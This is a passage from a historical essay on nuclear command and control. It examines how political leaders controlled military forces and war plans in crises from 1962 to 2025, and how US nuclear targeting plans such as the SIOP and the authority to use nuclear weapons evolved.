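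If the Soviet accounts of searchlights and cannon fire are right, American aircrews also went well beyond McNamara's signalling procedure. No one in Washington knew that the submarine carried a nuclear weapon.

When the captains returned home, a naval commission looked for rules they had broken. It accused Dubivko of violating secrecy and ignoring the manual on how to evade American forces. He answered that a submarine following the manual could never have reached its destination. To meet the timetable, which he believed political leaders had set, the submarines had to travel at 12 knots or more, but a diesel submarine trying to stay hidden normally made four or five. Marshal Andrei Grechko, who took the captains' reports in Moscow, reportedly said he would rather have sunk than surfaced. The navy's commander forbade anyone to punish them. Still, Moscow was harsher in examining the captains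 who had surfaced to recharge their batteries than in examining the officers who had shot down an American aircraft.

### Soviet and American failures compared

Bernstein thinks Khrushchev had no more control over the *B-59* than Kennedy had over the American incidents. This is broadly true, but the reasons differed. Although American communications were mostly good, nobody in Washington thought to ask about the Vandenberg test and the polar flights, which were routine. Routine harmed Khrushchev mainly at an earlier stage, when it helped to expose the missile sites.

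Lack of contact was mainly a Soviet problem. Kennedy remarked on 27 October that there is "always some SOB who doesn't get the word" (National Security Archive, 2022), which was almost literally true of the submariners. They did not know about the signals, and Arkhipov said they learned how close war had been only when they got home. In the shootdown, though, contact broke down within Cuba, between Pliyev and his deputies. A better radio link to Moscow would have helped only if the deputies had thought to bypass him.

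Kennedy and Khrushchev both had trouble with delegated authority. On the American side, Power announced his alert openly, and F-102 pilots were free to fire. On the Soviet side, Grechko, who lacked authority to fire, and Savitsky, who may have had it, each had to judge whether an American action was an attack. Leaders delegate this authority because officers may not have time to ask for orders, so officers are likely to use it when they know least about what their government wants.

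None of these officers openly refused an order. Katzenstein credits base commanders and submarine captains with stopping potentially catastrophic escalation. But on the *B-59*, according to Orlov and Ketov, Arkhipov had to calm the captain. Arkhipov was aboard because the brigade's senior officers had spread themselves among the submarines.

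## Did leaders gain tighter control in later crises?

In October 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev had trouble communicating with each other as well as with their own forces. Khrushchev's private letter of 26 October, which first hinted at a settlement, took nearly twelve hours to get from the American embassy in Moscow to the State Department. Kennedy's letters went through the same embassy and the same slow coding and translation. When Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to remove the missiles, he had his message read on Moscow radio to save time. Kennedy replied the same day, explaining that the official text had not yet reached him.

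In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line, the "hotline", which opened that August. It carried typed text between teleprinters in the two capitals and cut the time a message took from hours to minutes. But it did not speed up orders from Washington to American ships.

### The *Liberty*, June 1967

During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the U.S. Navy sent the intelligence ship *Liberty* to listen to the fighting from just outside Egypt's territorial waters, off the Sinai coast. Shortly before the patrol began, the ship's superiors sent at least five messages telling it to stay further out. According to Bouchard, the messages went to communications stations that were not handling the *Liberty*'s traffic, and the ship received none of them. The deputy commander of American naval forces in Europe later called this the Navy's worst communications failure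 ever.

On 8 June Israeli jets and torpedo boats attacked the ship, killing 34 men and wounding 171. Israel said that it had taken the *Liberty* for an Egyptian vessel. The American government accepted the apology but never officially accepted the explanation. Bouchard reconstructs the response from the Navy's message files, in local time:

- **2.00 p.m.** Israeli jets attack. The ship loses power and some of its radio equipment.
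- **About 2.30.** The carrier *Saratoga*, near Crete, hears the *Liberty*'s first call for help. It does not say who is attacking.
- **About 2.40.** Vice Admiral Martin, who commands the Sixth Fleet, orders two carriers to send aircraft. None are on alert for this, so crews must first fuel and arm them.
- **3.15.** Martin tells his superiors in Europe what he is doing. The torpedo boats break off their attack.
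- **3.45 to 4.00.** The aircraft take off. They expect to reach the *Liberty* at about 5.15.
- **4.14.** The American attaché's office in Tel Aviv reports that Israel has admitted attacking a ship by accident.
- **4.16.** The Joint Chiefs send permission to use force.
- **About 4.30.** Martin recalls the aircraft.
- **4.46.** The secretary of defence's permission to use force arrives.
- **5.29.** The Joint Chiefs withdraw their permission.

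Washington's orders therefore had no effect on what the fleet did. Bouchard argues that this was not decoupling, because Martin did what the president would have wanted. Martin's rules of engagement allowed the pilots to defend the *Liberty* but forbade them to chase anyone towards land for revenge. The argument is persuasive about the rescue, but it leaves out an earlier failure. The *Liberty* was close to the coast because an order to move away had not arrived, so its captain could not have known that he was going against anyone's wishes.

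The account of the rescue depends partly on letters that retired admirals wrote to Bouchard twenty years later. Some survivors say carriers had launched aircraft earlier and Washington called them back. James Ennes, an officer on the *Liberty*, wrote that these aircraft carried nuclear weapons. Bouchard thinks Ennes probably mistook training flights, or alert aircraft sent up to protect the carriers, for a rescue. He found no record of an earlier recall by telephone or radio, but says Martin may have received a spoken order to recall the later flight before the written order arrived.

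President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were on their way to the ship, and Kosygin passed this on to Egypt. Johnson said that they were going only to investigate, although they were armed and had orders to fight if necessary. His message could have kept Moscow from mistaking the flight for American intervention in the war, but Martin recalled the aircraft before anyone could test this. The hotline was fast, but Kosygin still had to decide whether to believe what Johnson told him.

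### The *Pueblo*, January 1968

Seven months later North Korea captured another intelligence ship, the *Pueblo*, in international waters off the port of Wonsan. The Navy had given it two machine guns because of the attack on the *Liberty*, but had no plan for helping it if someone attacked. The times in the table are in Korean time and come from Bouchard's chronology.

| Time, 23 January | Off Wonsan | Messages and orders |
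|---|---|---|
| 12.52 p.m. | A patrol boat has threatened to fire unless the ship stops | The *Pueblo* sends its first emergency report, which takes 23 minutes to reach the duty officer at naval headquarters in Japan |
| 1.18 | The North Koreans are preparing to board | The *Pueblo* sends a second report, which reaches the same officer in four minutes |
| 1.27 | The North Koreans open fire | |
| 1.43 | | The second report reaches the White House |
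| 1.53 | | The Fifth Air Force's duty officer hears by telephone |
| About 2.23 | | McNamara hears |
| 2.32 | North Koreans board the ship | |
| 2.38 | | The carrier *Enterprise* receives the second report |
| 3.06 | | The Seventh Fleet's commander orders the *Enterprise* north, but forbids any overt action for now. The carrier receives this at 3.50 |
| 4.11 | | Two fighters leave Okinawa. They have to refuel in South Korea |
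| 4.24 | | President Johnson hears |
| 4.45 | The *Pueblo* enters Wonsan | |
| 12.25 a.m., 24 January | | Washington orders forces to stay 80 nautical miles from North Korea |

Bouchard concludes that by the time senior officials knew of the emergency, they could no longer prevent the capture. The Washington time he gives for the boarding is nearly an hour too early, which exaggerates the delay. By his Korean times, McNamara learned of the emergency about nine minutes before the boarding, but that was too late to help because no aircraft were nearby.

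The Air Force had seven fighter-bombers on alert in South Korea, but all were fitted for nuclear weapons. Converting them took time, and the racks for conventional bombs had to come from Japan. The *Enterprise* was about 550 nautical miles away. Its captain thought he could have had twenty aircraft in the air in an hour and a half, and they would then have needed about another hour to reach the *Pueblo*. Another 24 attack aircraft were in Japan, at most an hour and twenty minutes from Wonsan, and Bouchard could not find out why none took off.

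Faster messages might still have saved the ship. Bouchard thinks the *Enterprise* could probably have had aircraft overhead before the *Pueblo* reached Wonsan if the headquarters in Japan had asked the carrier for help as soon as it had the first report. That report was late leaving Japan partly because the *Pueblo* had given it a low priority, so it waited behind other messages. But the headquarters staff had read it and done nothing, because it seemed milder than the harassment another intelligence ship, the *Banner*, had often met off China and the Soviet Union.

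In December the naval commander in Japan had rated the *Pueblo*'s mission a "minimal risk" because North Korea had not reacted to earlier ones. The fleet, the Pacific Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency all agreed. The proposal then went into a monthly list of several hundred missions, which the CIA and the State Department also reviewed, and the deputy secretary of defence approved the list on 29 December. On 21 January a North Korean squad sent to kill the South Korean president was stopped just short of his residence. Nobody stopped the *Pueblo*'s mission, which continued as a matter of routine. The many reviews had made it look safer than it was.

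The rules of engagement let commanders defend an American ship in international waters without asking anyone, but they needed the president's permission to attack North Korea itself. A House of Representatives subcommittee later concluded that they could have done more. The admiral in charge of the *Enterprise* group explained that nobody had asked him for support, that North Korea had more fighters, and that darkness would have fallen before his aircraft arrived.

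Johnson had no such difficulty controlling the response. The Joint Chiefs recommended an ultimatum backed by massed B-52 bombers, and the Navy planned to send a destroyer into Wonsan to tow the ship out. He rejected both and negotiated for eleven months to get the crew back.

### Why a leader may do better to stay out of the way

The *Liberty* and *Pueblo* incidents gave leaders a reason to connect every ship directly to Washington, but the *Liberty* case also suggests a risk in doing so. McNamara at first believed that Soviet forces had attacked the *Liberty*, and then that Egypt had. The Sixth Fleet's officers knew that no Soviet ships or aircraft were near the *Liberty*. Bouchard remarks that it was perhaps fortunate that McNamara could not control the fleet directly that afternoon. McNamara instead praised the carriers for taking time to find out who was responsible, although they had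 launched their aircraft before they knew.

Admiral Horacio Rivero, the Navy's second most senior officer in 1967, thought that a commander who asked permission to defend American forces under attack deserved to lose his job. That rule makes sense when a ship may sink within the hour, but it would have been a bad one for the submarine hunt of 1962, when each side might have thought it was defending itself.

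Direct control can also fail when orders arrive late. In 1967 the secretary of defence's permission to use force arrived about a quarter of an hour after Martin had recalled his aircraft. By then Martin knew that the attackers were Israeli and had stopped. Bouchard warns that in other circumstances such a message might restart a fight that the people on the scene had just ended. A leader who insists on deciding everything therefore needs current information as well as a fast connection, and needs to specify when his orders expire.

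### Nixon's secret alert, October 1969

During the nuclear alert of October 1969, the messages arrived on time. President Nixon wanted to end the Vietnam War and believed that Moscow could make North Vietnam compromise. He also thought that opponents would give way if they feared he was crazy enough to go much further than they expected, an idea known as the "madman theory". He had given Hanoi until 1 November to make progress in the peace talks, and his staff had planned to mine North Vietnam's harbours and bomb its cities. That October he gave up the attack and ordered a secret worldwide nuclear alert instead (Burr and Kimball, 2015).

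The alert had to be noticeable but not frightening. According to one planning paper published by the National Security Archive, the measures should "be readily apparent to Soviets as increased US readiness for confrontation". General Earle Wheeler, by then the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, instructed commanders to avoid threatening actions and left DEFCON levels unchanged.

Melvin Laird, the secretary of defence, had been sceptical of such signals since February and wanted to postpone this one. The Pentagon had already scheduled a worldwide exercise called HIGH HEELS, in which commanders practised using nuclear weapons. A Defense Intelligence Agency official warned that "a hazardous situation" could result if Soviet listeners picked up a practice order to use nuclear weapons while real bombers were getting ready. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, refused to wait, so Laird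 limited HIGH HEELS to officials in the Washington area. Officials had noticed the overlap in time to avoid the sort of coincidence that had occurred at Vandenberg in 1962.

The Joint Chiefs filled in the rest by asking commanders what they could offer. *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002) lists some of the replies. The Pacific commander suggested preparing more ships and air defence units and following Soviet submarines. He advised against extra spy flights near the Soviet Union because they might endanger the aircraft, and Pentagon planners also rejected them. To save money, Wheeler dropped a proposal to shadow Soviet merchant ships bound for North Vietnam. Kissinger and his deputy, Alexander Haig, had it restored, and on 20 October an American destroyer intercepted and followed the freighter *Svirsk*.

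The Strategic Air Command stopped its training flights on 13 October so that more bombers could stand ready on the ground. Crews resumed flying on the 18th and stopped again on the 25th. From the 27th to the 30th, in an operation called Giant Lance, B-52s carrying nuclear weapons flew a circuit over eastern Alaska. SAC had designed that circuit and several others in the late 1960s to give presidents options in a crisis. It had stopped routine flights with nuclear weapons in January 1968, after a B-52 carrying four bombs crashed in Greenland.

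In *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, Sagan and Suri (2003) judge that the alert Nixon ordered was both ineffective and dangerous. They write that officials fought some of his orders, ignored or manipulated others, and often carried them out only in part. They also write that commanders carried out other orders more vigorously than they had to, in ways that suited their own organisations. They call the alert "loosely coupled" to what Nixon had ordered.

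The papers that Burr and Kimball published support part of this. Laird argued openly against the timing but gave in when Kissinger insisted. The White House also got its way on the merchant ships once it noticed that they were missing from the plan. Neither case was defiance, and control was loose mainly because Nixon ordered a general effect and left each command to choose the actions. The commands chose things they already knew how to do, such as flying a prepared circuit, as Allison would have expected. Nixon seems to have wanted as many signals as possible, so it is hard to say that their choices thwarted him.

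Secrecy made this worse. The commanders never learned why they were doing it, and SAC officers guessed that it had to do with Vietnam. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011), Wheeler himself did not know the purpose. On 6 November he complained to Laird that it was hard to measure success when "the objectives of the test are unknown". He did know from a note of 9 October that Kissinger wanted to convince Moscow that the United States was getting ready for anything that might happen around 1 November, but he did not know what the Soviets were supposed to do in response.

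Historians still disagree about Nixon's motive. The State Department's historians, who had full access to the classified record, could not decide whether he wanted Soviet help over Vietnam or wanted to deter a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites, which American intelligence thought Moscow was considering. The Vietnam explanation is more likely. On 17 October Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary that Kissinger had told him about signals around the world "to try to jar Soviets" and North Vietnam. The evidence for the China explanation is less direct, mostly the intelligence reports and a vague sentence in Kissinger's memoirs.

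Soviet leaders had much less information. Laird's briefing papers for a meeting on 20 October, quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, included the question of whether anyone in Moscow or Hanoi was noticing. The Soviet navy had observed American ships moving in the Gulf of Aden, but the CIA reported on 27 October that it saw no sign of acute Soviet concern. A better communications system could not have helped, because Nixon's orders reached everyone they were meant to reach but hardly anyone could have explained what they meant.

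### The Mediterranean, October 1973

The next alert had a clearer purpose. On the night of 24 October 1973, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev warned that he might act alone to enforce a ceasefire between Egypt and Israel. Kissinger and a few other senior officials met at the White House and put American forces on DEFCON 3 shortly before midnight. Nixon did not attend, and it is still uncertain how far he took part in the decision. The armed forces followed the order, though Nixon's advisers may have bypassed him in giving it.

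Moscow sent no troops, but it may not have intended to. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended Politburo meetings during the war, wrote that the leaders were puzzled by the alert and decided not to answer it with one of their own. They did not show the same restraint at sea. More than 90 Soviet ships and about 60 American ones were in the Mediterranean, many within range of each other's missiles. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, the chief of naval operations, complained in his memoirs that Washington kept the American carriers in a fixed area and refused the fleet commander's requests to move them somewhere less exposed. Officials in Washington wanted the carriers to stay where Moscow would see them as a signal, while the commander wanted to survive the first few minutes of a battle. Bouchard describes this problem as a conflict between control at the top and flexibility on the scene.

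The Soviet fleet began intense practice attacks on the carriers only after the ceasefire had taken hold. Bouchard noticed the same sequence in 1968, when Soviet bombers, some with missiles visible under their wings, made mock attacks on American carriers in the Sea of Japan after talks about the *Pueblo* had begun. He thinks Moscow cautiously waited until a show of force was less likely to draw it into a war. But fleets stay in place for a while after a crisis eases, and their commanders may not have heard that their government no longer expects to fight. An admiral could then face what looked like an attack when his president thought the danger had passed.

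Someone in the capital could easily shorten that delay by telling the fleet about the diplomacy as well as giving it orders. Wheeler had asked for much the same thing in 1969.

### How alarmed was Moscow by Able Archer?

Able Archer was a yearly NATO exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The November 1983 exercise came two months after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner and six weeks after Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a false warning of American missiles. Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert and halted most other military flights.

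The usual response would have been to raise the readiness of American forces as well. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, advised his commander to wait and see, and they left readiness unchanged. Perroots disobeyed no one, since no order required an alert. He also did not know how nervous Soviet intelligence had become about a surprise attack. Like Martin in 1967, he used the discretion his post gave him, and in this case that discretion was probably important.

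Whether he prevented a war depends on how frightened Soviet leaders were. American intelligence analysts concluded in May 1984 that those leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent war. The president's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board disagreed in a 1990 report, kept secret until 2015, which said that the United States might unknowingly have put relations with Moscow on a hair trigger. The historian Simon Miles, who worked in East European archives, argued in 2020 that the exercise had caused no war scare and that Soviet bloc intelligence had recognised it as an exercise.

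They are partly describing different people. The alert in East Germany and Poland is well documented, and it shows that some Soviet commanders took precautions. It is much weaker evidence of what the Politburo believed, and no known record shows the Politburo discussing the exercise as the start of an attack. The commanders may have been following a rule to get ready whenever NATO rehearsed a nuclear war. If so, a NATO routine had set off a Soviet one, and the danger was that the Soviet alert would set off an American one. Leaders on both sides could have used the hotline that week, but they would first have had to realize that there was something to discuss.

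### India and Pakistan

The directors of military operations in India and Pakistan have had a telephone line between them since the early 1970s. On 9 March 2022 an Indian missile flew into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, killing no one. Pakistan said it carried no warhead, and outside experts identified it as a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile. Pakistan's military publicly described the flight the next day. India's defence ministry did not explain until 11 March, when it said a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had led to an accidental firing. Pakistan asked why India had not told it immediately.

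In August the Indian Air Force gave a different explanation, saying an inquiry had found that three officers departed from standard operating procedures. The government dismissed them. Both explanations may be true, but they call for different remedies. In most of the 1962 cases, people followed procedures that did not suit the crisis. Here, if the inquiry was right, the procedure was sound and the crew broke it. This was an accident, since no leader had given an order for anyone to distort. Command failed afterwards, when for two days nobody in authority used a working telephone line to say what had happened.

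In May 2025, India and Pakistan used the hotline between their directors of military operations to arrange a ceasefire. After gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, India attacked nine places in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir on the night of 6 May. Its government called the strikes "focused, measured and non-escalatory" and said they had hit no Pakistani military facilities. Fighting nevertheless grew over the next four days to include drones, missiles and attacks on air bases. On 10 May, India's foreign secretary announced that Pakistan's director of military operations had telephoned his Indian counterpart at 3.35 that afternoon, and that they had agreed to stop firing at 5.00. The hotline had also been available on the previous three days, but the two sides arranged a ceasefire only once both wanted one.

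The limits on the first night's targets may have led to the loss of Indian aircraft. In June an Indian naval officer, Captain Shiv Kumar, told a seminar in Indonesia that India had lost some aircraft only because political leaders had forbidden attacks on Pakistan's military bases and air defences. The Indian embassy replied that the press had quoted him out of context and that his point was that India's armed forces serve under civilian leaders. One officer's talk is weak evidence, and the Indian government has not published a full account of its losses. But if Kumar was right, the pilots obeyed an order that suited the government's political aim and left them exposed to attack, much as Zumwalt thought the carriers had been in 1973.

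Pakistan sent a less controlled signal. On the morning of 10 May, its military said that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that oversees the country's nuclear weapons. The defence minister then said that no meeting had taken place or was planned. Pakistan's army has long dominated security policy, so it is hard to tell whether the civilians had overruled the soldiers, whether both had agreed on a warning that they could withdraw, or whether one office had not told the other. Indian officials would have received both statements within hours and had the same trouble interpreting them.

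## How far do civilians control the war plans and the weapons?

In May 2025 outsiders could not tell whether ministers or soldiers controlled Pakistan's nuclear weapons, partly because "control" has several meanings. One group may write the plan for using the weapons, another may have the right to order their use, and a third may be able to fire them. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, observe that most nuclear-armed states, if not all, keep the authority to order use at a much higher level than the ability to fire. A state can also be strict about one kind of control and lax about another. American presidents have kept the right to order a nuclear attack since 1945, but for about thirty years they had little influence on what the attack would consist of.

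### The first single war plan

In the late 1950s each American commander who had nuclear weapons picked his own targets, and several often picked the same one. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) uses declassified papers to trace how this changed. In August 1959 General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, proposed a single plan, arranged in advance for "automatic execution to the maximum extent possible". The Navy fought hard to keep the Strategic Air Command (SAC) from writing it. The Air Force replied that SAC had the necessary computers, although a Navy inquiry later found that SAC used them for less than 5 per cent of the targeting work. Eisenhower wanted all the services to deliver the first blow together, and in August 1960 he sided with the Air Force. General Power, SAC's commander, also became head of the new planning staff.

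His staff produced the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP. The first version, SIOP-62, took effect in April 1961. If the United States had launched everything, more than 3,200 weapons would have gone to 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. One official estimate put the deaths at 285 million, which was probably too low because the planners worked mainly from blast effects and largely ignored fire.

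Eisenhower had wanted a smaller attack plan. In November 1958 he told his advisers that there was a limit to the devastation people could endure. He asked which targets would paralyse the Soviet Union most economically, instead of aiming for "100 per cent pulverization". Two years later his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, studied the finished plan in Omaha and reported back. Eisenhower told an aide that it frightened the devil out of him. But he had contributed to the plan in February 1960 by approving the policy behind it, which called for a mixture of military and city targets.

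### Where the plan went beyond its guidance

The Joint Chiefs had set goals for Power's staff, including a 90 per cent chance of severe damage to Soviet nuclear bases and at least a 75 per cent chance that the weapons needed for a target would reach it. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) reports that the chance of arrival in the finished plan averaged 85 per cent and was 97 per cent for 202 of the aim points.

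These differences look small but are expensive. When Robert McNamara visited Omaha in February 1961, the Pentagon's head of research, Herbert York, told him that lowering the required chance of severe damage from 90 to 70 per cent would halve the forces needed, while raising it to 99 would double them. His figures follow from simple probability. If each weapon has the same independent chance *p* of success, the number needed for an overall chance *D* is

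*n* = ln(1 − *D*) / ln(1 − *p*).

Going from 90 to 99 per cent doubles *n*, whatever the value of *p*, and going from 90 down to 70 roughly halves it. By the same formula, raising the chance of arrival from 75 to 85 per cent takes about 37 per cent more weapons, and raising it from 75 to 97 takes two and a half times as many.

The planners broke no rule by exceeding a minimum, and they could not send part of a weapon. If one bomber had a 70 per cent chance of getting through, it fell short of the required 75 per cent, and adding a second raised the chance to 91 per cent. Rounding up like this could easily produce an average of 85 per cent. But adding a second weapon to meet the requirement can never raise the chance above 94 per cent, so the planners must have chosen the 97 per cent for other reasons.

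They did exceed two limits. Their strikes would have produced more fallout than the Joint Chiefs allowed. Power's staff also put the Soviet Union, China and other communist countries on one list, although a policy paper that Eisenhower had approved in 1959 distinguished between them. Under that policy, the United States would attack targets in the Soviet Union, and would attack those in China and the other communist countries "as necessary".

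General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, objected to the plan. According to a story that the journalist Fred Kaplan collected in interviews, Shoup asked Power whether the plan could leave out China if China was not in the war. Power said he hoped nobody would think of that, because it would "really screw up the plan". The exact words may have been embellished in retelling, but Shoup put the same objection in writing in February 1961. An estimate published by Unredacted (2011) put the potential death toll at 108 million in the Soviet Union, 104 million in China and 2.3 million in Poland.

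The planners said they had designed the plan "for execution as a whole", and that leaving out any category of targets would make the rest of the attack less effective. This was because the first weapons had to destroy air defences so that later bombers could get through, and each bomber and missile followed a timing sheet that kept it clear of the others' explosions. A president who removed a few air defence sites from the target list at the last moment might have sent crews to their deaths. Twining had also argued that victory in a general war was so important that any error should be on the safe side.

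This explains why the plan was hard to change in an emergency, but not why the planners hadn't made China a separate part from the start, as they did in later versions. Admiral Roy Johnson, Power's deputy on the planning staff from 1961 to 1963, said that SAC wanted overkill because it raised SAC's prestige and justified more forces and a larger budget. Johnson belonged to the rival service, but the incentive he described was real. The National Security Archive (2018) notes that as intelligence found more Soviet nuclear sites, the target list grew, and the Pentagon's requirement for warheads grew with it.

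### Kennedy and McNamara ask for smaller options

SIOP-62 contained sixteen options, but they differed only in how much time the forces had to prepare. In the first, the bombers and missiles on alert left at once, while the last allowed 28 hours to launch everything. The options let the planners describe the plan as flexible, but gave a president no way to fight a smaller war.

In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the White House aide Carl Kaysen proposed an alternative to SIOP-62. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a memorandum to General Taylor, describes it as a small surprise attack on the Soviet forces that could reach the United States. It would have killed far fewer people, but it was also a first strike. People have disagreed about limited options ever since, because having them might let a president destroy less in a war but might also make a president readier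 to start one.

The next version, SIOP-63, took effect in August 1962 and was in force during the missile crisis. McNamara wanted to be able to attack Soviet forces while sparing cities, hoping the Soviets would do the same. The Joint Chiefs wrote more detailed guidance, and Power's staff turned it into five main options. The staff's historians said these allowed as many as 4,000 courses of action, but an insider later called them "five choices for massive retaliation". The planners assigned about 80 weapons to the Moscow area alone.

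The official history of SIOP-63, written at SAC, gives two reasons for doubting McNamara's approach. First, nobody could know whether Soviet leaders would accept his reasoning and spare American cities. Second, a selective war required central control, which a nuclear attack would probably destroy because communications were so vulnerable. Both objections were serious, but the second was also an argument for better communications, and it did not justify making each option so large.

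### Nixon's directive of 1974

Nixon and Kissinger heard their first briefing on the SIOP a week after Nixon took office in January 1969, and it startled them. Burr (2005), in *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People*, gives the size of the five options as they stood in 1971:

| Option | Weapons | Installations attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Strike first: nuclear forces and command centres outside cities | 3,200 | 1,700 |
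| Strike first: the same, plus other military targets outside cities | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Strike first: all of these, plus nuclear forces in cities, and industry | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliate: all categories | 4,000 | 6,400 |
| Retaliate: military targets outside cities only | 3,200 | 2,100 |

By then, a president could leave whole countries, including China, out of an attack. But the smallest option still used more than three-quarters as many weapons as the largest.

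Kissinger had trouble even finding out what was in the SIOP. In 1969 the Joint Chiefs reported that the plan was fine as it was and that changes would weaken it. After Kissinger visited Omaha in March 1970, SAC's commander, General Bruce Holloway, reported that his staff had deliberately not gone into certain aspects of the plan. The staff were withholding information from civilian leaders, which is more serious than continuing a routine that nobody has questioned.

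The White House caused some of the delay. Nixon showed little enthusiasm in July 1970 when Kissinger asked him to order a study. In 1972 Laird appointed a panel under John Foster, the Pentagon's research director. The panel's work led to a wider government study, which Kissinger received in the summer of 1973 (National Institute for Public Policy, 2023). According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*, the smallest option in recent versions of the war plan used 2,500 warheads, and no national policy guided planners in preparing more limited options.

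On 17 January 1974 Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242), which told the Pentagon to prepare a wide range of limited nuclear options. The aim was to end a war at the lowest feasible level of conflict. A paper from this period, printed in the *National Security Policy* volume of Foreign Relations of the United States, claims that until then there had been "no Presidential guidance" on how to plan for a nuclear conflict. That was an exaggeration, since Eisenhower had approved the 1959 policy and the mixture of targets, but no president had set out in a directive of his own what the options should be.

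Military officers had warned that the work would be slow and perhaps pointless. The director of the Joint Staff thought it would take up to two years. John Meyer, SAC's commander in 1973, doubted that Soviet leaders would regard an attack of more than a few missiles as limited. An earlier Pentagon study had found that American command centres could carry out a prepared attack but probably could not survive to run a limited nuclear war. Some of Kissinger's staff also had doubts.

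The Pentagon's detailed guidance of April 1974 spelled out the large attacks but discussed limited ones only in general terms. It still called for damage to about 70 per cent of the industry that supported the Soviet or Chinese war effort. The new plan, SIOP-5, took effect early in 1976, fifteen years after McNamara's first visit to Omaha. A Carter administration memorandum in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States 1977–1980 Volume IV National Security Policy* lists parts of NSDM-242 that nobody had carried out effectively. According to the memorandum, plans will reflect a president's preferences only if he and the planners are in repeated contact. Presidents and their advisers had mostly set general aims and then left planners to decide how many weapons those aims required.

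### Civilians go through the target list

Franklin Miller, a civilian official in the Pentagon, began to check the war plan in the 1980s, under Reagan. Between 1989 and 1991, when Dick Cheney was secretary of defence, Miller's staff were able to examine the targeting in detail. According to Fred Kaplan's book *The Bomb*, as retold in a Carnegie Endowment (2020) review, Miller's colleague Gil Klinger drew a circle with a fifty-mile radius around Moscow and counted 689 weapons aimed inside it. The circle probably does not match the area that had about 80 weapons in SIOP-63, so the two figures are only a rough guide to how much the plan grew.

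The planners said they did not have enough warheads to destroy all the targets that threatened the United States. According to a blog summary, the video history *U.S. Strategic Nuclear Policy* traces this to the severe damage the planners thought they had to cause. If they assigned several weapons to every target to be nearly sure of destroying it, they would run short however many warheads they had. The damage requirements became more reasonable under Cheney.

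By then the reformers also had an ally in charge of the planners. General Lee Butler took command of SAC in January 1991 and read through the SIOP page by page. A passage from Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control*, reproduced in the blog post *Nuclear Targeting Strategy* (2017), says that Butler eliminated about 75 per cent of the targets. It quotes him as later calling the SIOP, with the possible exception of the Soviet plan, the "most absurd and irresponsible document" he had ever reviewed.

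It is hard to say how much of the cut civilian control caused. The Arms Control Association's review of Kaplan's book gives most of the credit to Miller's group, while Butler's account gives more to Butler. The Warsaw Pact was also collapsing, which would have removed many targets in eastern Europe no matter who reviewed the list. Klinger's count is the best evidence for the civilians' part, because the excess around Moscow was unrelated to targets in Poland or Hungary. Unlike Kissinger, Miller could see the targets and stayed in the Pentagon long enough to check what the planners did with each new instruction. In *General Lee Butler Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, Butler describes the secrecy around nuclear planning as "virtually impenetrable" even to people inside the system.

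### Eisenhower's orders in advance

Power's staff could choose the targets of a nuclear attack, but they had no right to order one. A few commanders had that right under certain conditions. Feaver and Geers's *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* takes its title from the instructions in which Eisenhower gave them this right. In May 1957 he authorised the armed forces to use nuclear weapons if there was no time for a decision by the president or his lawful substitute. The declassified texts cover the defence of American territory and of major American forces abroad or at sea, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States.

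Eisenhower wrote parts of the predelegation instructions himself and asked the secretary of defence to brief each commander, so that all would understand both their wording and their intent. He disliked the policy but accepted it because a surprise attack might kill him or cut him off from his commanders. Under predelegation, a president's orders could still have legal force after his death. The policy was also cheap, while communications that could survive any attack would have been expensive and perhaps impossible to build.

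Between Eisenhower's presidency and Ford's, up to seven senior commanders held this authority. Some of them interpreted it broadly. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, then SAC's commander, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. He was describing a first strike on his own initiative, though he may have been boasting. Feaver and Geers also say that General Lauris Norstad, the NATO commander, had advance authority in October 1962 to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked western Europe. If so, Kennedy withdrew part of that authority with his special order about the Jupiters.

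The instructions for what to do if the president was dead or missing were cruder than most presidents would have wanted. Until October 1968 they called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, so a commander who followed them might have destroyed China because of a Soviet attack. Johnson's advisers recommended changes that would let commanders limit retaliation to the country that attacked, and would keep the response to a conventional attack non-nuclear.

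In 1976 the government reportedly planned to revoke some or all of these arrangements. Planners were still discussing predelegation in the 1980s, and it is not publicly known whether any remains in force. Presidents had chosen to share their authority, so these arrangements were not acts of defiance, as LeMay's remark was.

### The president's sole authority

On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered the military to drop no more atomic bombs without his express permission. The rule that only the president can authorize the use of nuclear weapons therefore began as a way to keep generals from making that decision, though its critics now worry more about the president than about the generals.

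A military aide carrying the war plans and communications equipment always stays close to the president. The president can consult advisers before ordering the use of nuclear weapons, but he does not have to. He proves who he is with a code printed on a card, and the Pentagon's command centre sends his order to the crews. Neither the secretary of defence nor the chairman of the Joint Chiefs can veto it.

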